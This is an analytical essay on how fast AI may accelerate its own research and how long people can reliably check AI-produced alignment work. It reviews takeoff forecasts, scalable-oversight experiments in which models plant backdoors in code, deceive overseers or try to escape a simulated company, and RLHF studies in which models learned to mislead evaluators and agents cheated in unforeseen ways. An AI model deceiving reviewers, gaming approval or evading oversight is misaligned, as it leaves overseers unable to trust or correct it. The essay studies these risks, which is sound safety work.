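In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) reported the losses of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

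*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws make this more surprising. They have the form

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software), E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the distance to the floor shrinks by the same factor every year, and so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. To make loss fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of C would have to grow more than seven times as fast.

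That doesn't mean research sped up sevenfold, because C includes hardware, and one much larger training run would steepen the line without any help from AI. The steep line also depends on the few models released since February. Loss also leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan (2026) emphasised in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own curve in reply. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that openly available reasoning models would still improve about half as fast if their pretraining loss stopped falling.

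So the record can't give us a number for the feedback model, but it does show that something sped up sharply at a second company in 2026, on a measure that reinforcement learning can't affect.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out the required labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it.

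She starts from the fact that AI capability, measured as effective compute, grows through more hardware and through better software. Researchers only affect the software. If hardware keeps growing at its old rate, the software has to provide all of the extra progress. Let P be the new overall pace as a multiple of the old one, and s the share of earlier progress that came from software. The software pace then has to rise by a factor of

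A = 1 + (P − 1) ÷ s

With P = 2, this gives 2.5 if software previously supplied two-thirds of progress and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better software also takes experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combine as in a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model in economics:

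research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With computing power unchanged, output doubles only if labour quadruples. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step raises the figure again. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift has to be around 10, though she calls the number very uncertain. She compares it to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues.

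Only part of the acceleration comes from AI, and counting only that part lowers the figure. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, the AI-driven pace is about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws the same figure from METR's assessment. The same steps as before give a software pace of 2.1 to 2.4 and an uplift of about 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

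Can researchers really be working ten times as fast? Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, Cotra writes. Measurements from earlier in 2026 are far lower:

- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) calculated what the figure would mean if the code were as good as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, from coding help alone.
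- In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by three times.
- METR (2026) also ran a controlled trial with software developers but considers the result unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and this probably made the measured speed-up too small.

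These figures conflict with Cotra's less than they seem to. If we run her steps backwards, an uplift of 2.83 gives a software pace of 1.7 and an overall pace of 1.3 to 1.5, which is plausible for the spring. But for coding help alone to produce an uplift of 10, researchers would have to produce 100 times as much code. Either AI now also helps a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments, or the uplift is well below 10. Which of these is true matters for the checkable period, because alignment research is hard to check mostly where it involves choosing and interpreting experiments.

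### The feedback equation

Suppose now that AI supplies all the research effort. Better software then makes the AI researchers more effective, and they improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies down depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

To double the software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. But the AI doing the work is now twice as productive, because its software is twice as good. The time for each doubling is therefore

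2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times the time for the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates with no extra hardware, which people in the field call a software-only singularity or software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last.

Take five doublings, which make the software 32 times as efficient, and let the first take three months:

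| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 12 months |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 30 months |

If the checkable period spans five doublings, it could last eight months or two and a half years, depending only on r. If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about ten months. Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall, but nobody knows whether that would happen before or after people can no longer check the work.

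The starting doubling time of three months is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls fourfold each year, efficiency doubles every six months, and research at twice that speed would double it every three months.

#### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times a program's efficiency has doubled with how many times the total effort spent on it has doubled. In 2024, economists and forecasters at Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 for AI software at the moment of full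 automation, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

A range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r covers almost every possible answer, and better statistics on the same data may not narrow it much. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some doubtful assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. If cumulative effort doubles one and a half times a year and software efficiency triples each year, r is about 1.1 and the five doublings take 14 months. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, r is 2.2 and the doublings take eight months.

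Historical software progress also includes gains from better training data. Companies paid human experts to write some of that data, and a million AI researchers might not speed up its supply. If so, the historical r would be too high for a future in which only AI labour grows.

### Does computing power for experiments limit the process?

The equation leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to test ideas. The researchers can copy themselves, but a company can't double its chips every few months. With Cotra's Cobb-Douglas assumption and a fixed stock of chips, doubling the productivity of the AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 0.5) times as long as the last, so r has to be above 2, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. With r = 1.2, the five doublings take 25 months instead of 12.

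One reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Research output then doubles, and the original equation holds. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas on the largest models, which keep growing, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise.

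In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies to test whether labour can substitute for compute. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, they found that labour was a good substitute. When they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, they found that labour and compute were strong complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The answer depends almost entirely on which kind of experiment matters, which they could not determine from their data.

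Cobb-Douglas may also be too generous to labour, because it lets output grow without limit as labour does. A more general formula allows for a ceiling:

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, even infinite labour can't raise output above 2^(−1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 32 for ρ = −0.2.

On METR's figures, an AI-driven pace of 1.7 needs a software pace of 2.1 to 2.4, which is above the ceiling for ρ = −1. So if METR is right about AI's share, the tightest version of the compute bottleneck is already wrong. A ceiling of 4 fits, but researchers would then need an uplift of about eight to reach a software pace of 2.2, compared with about five under Cobb-Douglas. A very high labour uplift could therefore mean either that progress is about to run away or that labour has become much less useful at the margin. With a ceiling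 of 4, the software pace could never go much beyond 1.8 times what it is now.

Measuring both uplift and software progress at the same company over several months would distinguish these cases. METR had access to such data and, according to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's discussion of particular bottlenecks is redacted.

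### How long the models give between milestones

Forecasters have built several models of takeoff, the period between AI that automates much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. For estimating how long people will be able to check AI systems' alignment research, the useful output of these models is the time between two milestones.

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023) introduced the approach that later models followed. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that closing this gap would take about 10,000 times more effective compute, or about 13 doublings. He then simulated how fast effective compute would grow as spending rose and AI automated more of the research. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years, with a one-in-four chance that it would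 take less than one. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast (2025) first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI. It put the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to an AI researcher far better than any person at about 19 years. It also estimated that AI would multiply the pace of research by 25 at the start of this step and by 250 at the end. Nineteen years of work would take nine months at 25 times the pace and less than one month at 250 times, so the step would take a few months. The whole takeoff, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, would take roughly a year in this forecast.

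That forecast depends on judgements about 19 years of research nobody has done. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced some of those judgements with an explicit feedback loop. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI has automated coding, taste is the main thing that can still improve without more chips. Takeoff is then fast only if each doubling of effective compute improves taste enough to outweigh diminishing returns, which is another form of the condition r > 1. Lifland was uncertain whether this would hold, so he gave a wide range at the time for how long it would take to get from an automated coder to superintelligence.

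Thomas Kwa of METR thought that model had too many parts. His *A Simpler AI Timelines Model Predicts 99% AI R&D Automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses only labour, compute, diminishing returns and a share of automated work that rises along an S-curve. He deliberately left out full automation and superhuman research taste, the two features that make takeoff fast in the AI Futures Model. His median date for 99% automation was late 2032, and in most of his simulations AI software was at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035. The model has no milestone for superintelligence, so it can't be used to estimate the length of a takeoff. But it suggests that, even without the most dramatic assumptions, enormous change would follow within a few years of near-complete automation.

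#### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029. All of the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

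They reached this by several routes:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
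| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first four rows extend trends without modelling any further speed-up from automation. The last row uses the full model. The forecasters ran it many times with different assumptions, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at when a SAR arrived in those runs. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up had been growing too fast in many of the runs they had kept.

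The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all of them use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic and its staff, and an error in those numbers would shift the results together. In August, the same forecasters called it a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness that three of their methods agreed on when an automated coder would arrive. But even the fastest of their model's forecasts at that time gave less than a 4% chance of the pace that METR reported three months later.

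The update's most useful forecast for the length of takeoff is a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. No SAR had arrived when the forecasters wrote this on 10 November 2026, so if TED-AI does arrive before 2028, the gap between the two can be at most 14 months. The forecasts therefore imply at least a 35% to 65% chance of a gap that short. The forecasters' full probability would be higher, because a short gap could also begin later.

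| Model | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | Median about 3 years |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | TED-AI | At least 35–65% under 14 months |
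| Davidson's toy model, November 2026 | Now | Superintelligence | About 1 year, if software alone can sustain the acceleration |

Forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive have changed more than forecasts of how long the period after it will last. In December 2025, Lifland expected the automated coder in the 2030s, but by November 2026 he expected it very soon. Over the same time, the forecast length of the period after it stayed between several months and a few years.

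#### What the earlier model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. They suspect that one of the likelier sources is how the model treats coding AI that falls just short of a full automated coder.

Their simple August forecast assumed that coding uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all human coders. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the uplift is already 10, as Cotra estimates for research labour as a whole, growing from 9 to 19 takes only 1.1 doublings, or between five and six months. An error in estimating how much today's AI helps can therefore move the milestone by more than a year, even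 if the growth rate is right.

### The case for slower change

Many critics accept that Anthropic's models are improving faster but doubt that AI is the cause. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of frontier progress had already doubled in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which they train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

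Epoch AI found evidence that fits this account. On three of four measures, progress accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. Another commenter, Matheus Popst, expects the acceleration to be temporary because companies can't keep scaling up expensive new training methods so quickly, which is much the same reason one analysis gave for slower growth in time horizons. He adds that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers useful help with coding.

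This is a serious objection, and METR partly concedes it by saying that other factors probably mattered in late 2025. METR's claim about AI concerns the months since then, and the evidence for it is mostly redacted. OpenAI's loss record gives the claim some independent support, because reinforcement learning can't explain why pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, although a larger training run could. The next year should help show which explanation is right. If reasoning training caused a single change of pace, Anthropic's progress should continue in a straight line at the new rate, whereas if AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve.

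The checkable period is much shorter if progress keeps accelerating than if it speeds up once and then holds steady. Suppose the period covers an amount of progress that would have taken four years at the old rate. At a steady doubled pace, it lasts two years. If the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year, the period lasts about 15 months.

Even if AI is the cause, the parts of research it can't do may come to dominate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

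1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

times as fast. With 90% of the work sped up a hundredfold, the total speed-up is 9.2. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the idea to the AI 2027 scenario, whose forecasters needed research to go 250 times as fast before superintelligence. If even 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the limit would be 100. Waiting for chips, for approval or for a person to read the results would be enough.

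Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff reply that the remaining 1% won't stay fixed, because AI will learn to do some of it and a company waiting on one step will reorganise to avoid it. Against this, Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". A company reorganising in this way could remove human review, which would speed up the research. The checkable period would then end because the company chose to stop checking, even if people were still able to.

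Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues more broadly that debates about an intelligence explosion treat technical skill as the main driver of progress, when intense competition between companies was probably a bigger one in 2025. If so, multiplying the number of researchers would matter less than it does in these models. But competition also pushes companies to automate research as early as possible and to check it less.

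Training time also slows the loop, because a new algorithm doesn't improve the AI's abilities until somebody trains a new model with it. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model in August, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling of software takes about three weeks. If a training run takes three months, several doublings have to wait for the same run, and the next model includes all of them. People would check the same AI for three months, then face a larger jump in ability than any they had dealt with before.

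## How large a lead in ability defeats human checking

How long people can check AI systems' research depends on how fast AI improves and how far it can get ahead of its reviewers before they approve wrong results. If reviewers have to be as capable as the author, people can check the work reliably only until about the time AI matches the best researchers. If judging work is much easier than producing it, they can continue well after that.

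### Is judging easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike argues that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, football spectators can tell who is winning although few of them could play. Most computer scientists believe that many mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

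That figure is weaker than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers with the same blind spots can make the same mistakes.

Leike acknowledges exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

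The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which explains his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house, from the refrigerator to the flip-flops, have defects he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for these defects when he bought the goods, so the makers had no reason to fix them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people don't understand what they want well enough to notice what is missing. More time won't always help, since a biology paper, for example, may not contain enough information for a reader to tell whether its main result is true.

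One reply is that the claim only compares how hard it is to check work with how hard it is to do it, so a bad refrigerator counts against the claim only if building a better one is easier than noticing the defects. This is correct, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a model is safe. That person needs to catch the serious errors, however hard the research was to do.

A better reply is that reviewers can refuse work they cannot check. It is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of two primes, but someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can supply them, and then the check is easy. Reviewers can likewise ask an AI for evidence and send back anything too obscure to follow. They can also ask a second AI to look for flaws, though they can confirm only the flaws it reports and cannot rule out others.

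A commenter on Wentworth's essay separates work that leaves a reviewer unsure from work that a reviewer wrongly feels sure about. Reviewers can reject work they find unclear, though this throws away some good research. They would still accept bad work that they feel sure about, so human checking depends on how often reviewers are confident and wrong.

| What the reviewer has to establish | Is judging easier than producing? |
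|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | Yes, because a computer can check every step |
| A method raises a given score | Usually, if the reviewer can rerun it on new data |
| A flaw that somebody reports is real | Usually, because the reviewer knows where to look |
| Code has no hidden flaw | Often not, because the author needs one hiding place and the reviewer has to search everywhere |
| A result will hold for a smarter future model | Unknown, because nobody can test it yet |

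### Putting the lead on a scale

Where judging work is easier than producing it, reviewers have an advantage over an author of similar ability, but an author who is far enough ahead can overcome it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly that advantage disappears as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one model tries to get away with something and the other, usually weaker, tries to stop it.

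They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating E_G and its adversary has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

| Adversary's lead in the game | Overseer wins |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
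| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9% |
| 800 points | 1% |

In Elo ratings, every 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which uses Elo ratings to study how AI agents spend computing power, illustrates this with independent sampling, which gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If two players are equally skilled, but one submits the best of ten attempts and the other makes only one, the first will win ten times out of 11.

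Engels and colleagues gave each model three kinds of rating, because general ability is not the same as skill at oversight. For general ability, they used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer. In each game, they gave the model one rating as overseer and another as adversary. They modelled skill in a game as flat for models too weak to play, then rising in a straight line with general ability, then flat again once a model cannot play any better.

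In the simplest case, both roles gain m game points for each point of general ability. Let A be the overseer's advantage in game points when both sides have the same general ability, and let Δ be the adversary's lead in general ability. The overseer then wins with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((mΔ − A) ÷ 400))

Leike is in effect claiming that A is above zero. The overseer wins more often than it loses until Δ reaches A ÷ m. If A is 400 and m is 1, the overseer wins 91% of the time against an equally able adversary, 50% against one with a 400-point lead, and 9% against one with an 800-point lead.

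In the actual games, m differed between the roles. When models tried to spot a hidden deceiver in a group, general ability helped the overseers more than the deceiver. When a judge had to decide which of two debating models was right, ability improved the judge's success but not the debaters'. When one model hid malicious behaviour in code and another looked for it, ability helped the attacker more. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because stronger attackers mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no better hidden.

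#### Success at a 400-point gap

In nested oversight, a weak overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on up to a model much stronger than the overseer. Each gap is smaller than in a direct check, but every step has to succeed. With A = 400 and m = 1, a single step across 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

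Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. With the adversary 400 points ahead in general ability, their estimates of overall success were:

| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Spotting a deceiver in a group | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Keeping an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Oversight does badly in all four games at this gap. Debate has a much higher win rate than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. According to the online summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, win rates fall quickly towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

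### Turning a lead into a length of time

Suppose AI becomes useful when its lead over reviewers is Δ₁, which is negative if it is still behind them, and checking fails when the lead is Δ₂. If AI gains R points a year and the reviewers don't improve, the checkable period lasts

L = (Δ₂ − Δ₁) ÷ R

The models in the experiment give a rough value for R. Google released Gemini Pro (rated 1131) in December 2023 and Gemini 2.0 Flash (rated 1356) in February 2025, a gain of 225 points in 14 months, or about 190 a year. Gemini Pro was not the best model of its day, so the best models probably gained more slowly. Progress has sped up since, so the table uses both 200 and 400 points a year. It assumes that A is 400, m is 1, and AI becomes useful when it is as able as its reviewers.

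| Success rate below which checking has failed | Lead at that point | At 200 points a year | At 400 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 points | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 75% | 209 points | 13 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 400 points | 24 months | 12 months |

The required success rate matters far more here than the pace of progress. Reviewers with this advantage catch 91% of errors when AI is level with them, so requiring 90% leaves almost no time. If AI becomes useful while it is still 100 points behind, every figure in the table grows by six months at the slower pace or three at the faster one.

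As with the time horizon, assisted checking slows this down, because R is then only the AI author's rate of improvement minus that of the reviewers' AI assistant.

#### Why games between AIs are weak evidence

These results don't show where people fall on the scale. Nobody has measured A or m for researchers judging alignment work, and Chatbot Arena scores measure how much people like a model's answers, which may have little to do with research ability.

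The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models that Engels and colleagues list have ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two is 274 points, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue. All of these models are now far behind the best current models.

The AI overseers may also have been worse than human ones. Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to humans, even where the AI overseers missed them. A researcher with a week to spend can rerun an experiment or ask a colleague, which these overseers could not do.

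On the other hand, the games were in some ways easier to oversee than research. Each had an adversary and a definite right answer, and the overseer knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, whereas reviewers of a safety paper have to work out for themselves what might be wrong with it. The adversaries were also playing a role that a prompt gave them, and a model that training had made deceptive might be much better at deceiving the overseer.

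The games still show that a lead in general ability has no fixed effect. The same 400-point lead can be harmless or decisive, depending on A and m.

### What happens when people do the checking

In some experiments, AI has already judged better than human reviewers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several people 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker that searched the web 87.7%.

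Human checks can still be useful when an AI is better on average. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's vote for these sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The AI was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so under this scheme nobody checked them.

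#### Help that misleads

Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict from the AI, clearly improved accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw this evidence did better than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right, up to 86%, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made little difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

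The benefits also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced it. Assistance therefore needs retesting when the reviewers change, even if the AI does not.

These were members of the public checking single sentences, and experts reading research may resist bad advice better. But two recent studies of people doing more open-ended judging found large effects too:

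- In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers at a company looked for mistakes in AI-made video advertisements. On average, they marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes when they worked alone. When they could see an AI's findings, a majority marked it as wrong in 58% of the same scenes. Each review took a median of 4.1 minutes instead of 2.9. This may mean that they caught many more real mistakes, since one reviewer's attention had faded without the findings. But reviewers who simply copied the AI would also have marked more scenes.
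- In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper on the basis of one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper proves very little, but if a shared critique makes reviewers think alike, four reviewers provide less protection than they appear to.

#### When a critique helps a weaker judge

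In his 2022 essay, Leike reported that people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques, though the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't superhuman. Jain and colleagues describe a less encouraging later result with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise other models' answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

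In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved coding problems and visual logic puzzles and defended its answers to a weaker AI judge. In some runs, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the answers. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

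The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested its claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked far less when the critic took part and only summarised what each side had argued. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

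The critic helped the judge despite a large lead in ability. In one pairing, the critic could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%, a gap of about 430 Elo points if we treat each puzzle as an opponent. The critic still raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points. This Elo scale isn't the same as Chatbot Arena's, and the improvement doesn't make the judge reliable. The puzzles also have rules that even a weak judge can apply to a specific objection, and Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the result carries over to fuzzy tasks.

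### Training on approval makes errors harder to see

The errors discussed so far are mistakes the AI happened to make. But companies train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This rewards answers for looking right, so it can change which errors remain.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after ordinary RLHF. Without being told to deceive, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its code became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect in AI assistants. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace scenario, the assistants also made more unverified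 claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

A more accurate AI can leave more errors in the work that reviewers approve if its wrong papers are more convincing. As an invented example, suppose an AI writes 1,000 papers, of which 300 are wrong. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct papers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 630 correct and 60 wrong papers pass, and 8.7% of the approved papers are wrong. A new model also writes 1,000 papers, and only 150 are wrong, but reviewers approve 60% of those because they are more convincing. Now 765 correct and 90 wrong papers pass, and 10.5% of the approved papers are wrong. A company that tracked only the approval rate would see an improvement, from 69% to 86%.

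### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues apply this concern to alignment research as a whole. They assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own, but they worry that honest errors could still lead a company to release a dangerous model. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming. Researchers have to infer this from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and deciding how much that evidence shows is a fuzzy task.

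Human scientists get such judgements wrong too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. That mistake did little harm before it was corrected, but a company that releases a dangerous model because of a wrong assessment might not get the chance to fix it.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. The first is that training an AI on approval concentrates its errors where reviewers don't look. Human researchers also want approval, but training optimises an AI for it more strongly. The RLHF studies already show this effect in models much weaker than today's.

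AIs also make mistakes that people would not think of. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An AI can make such mistakes because it is different from people, even if it is no more capable. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, the agents already found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted.

The third reason is that copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Ten copies may therefore all give the same wrong answer, whereas ten human teams might make different errors, and somebody would notice that they disagreed. This too applies to any copied model, however able it is.

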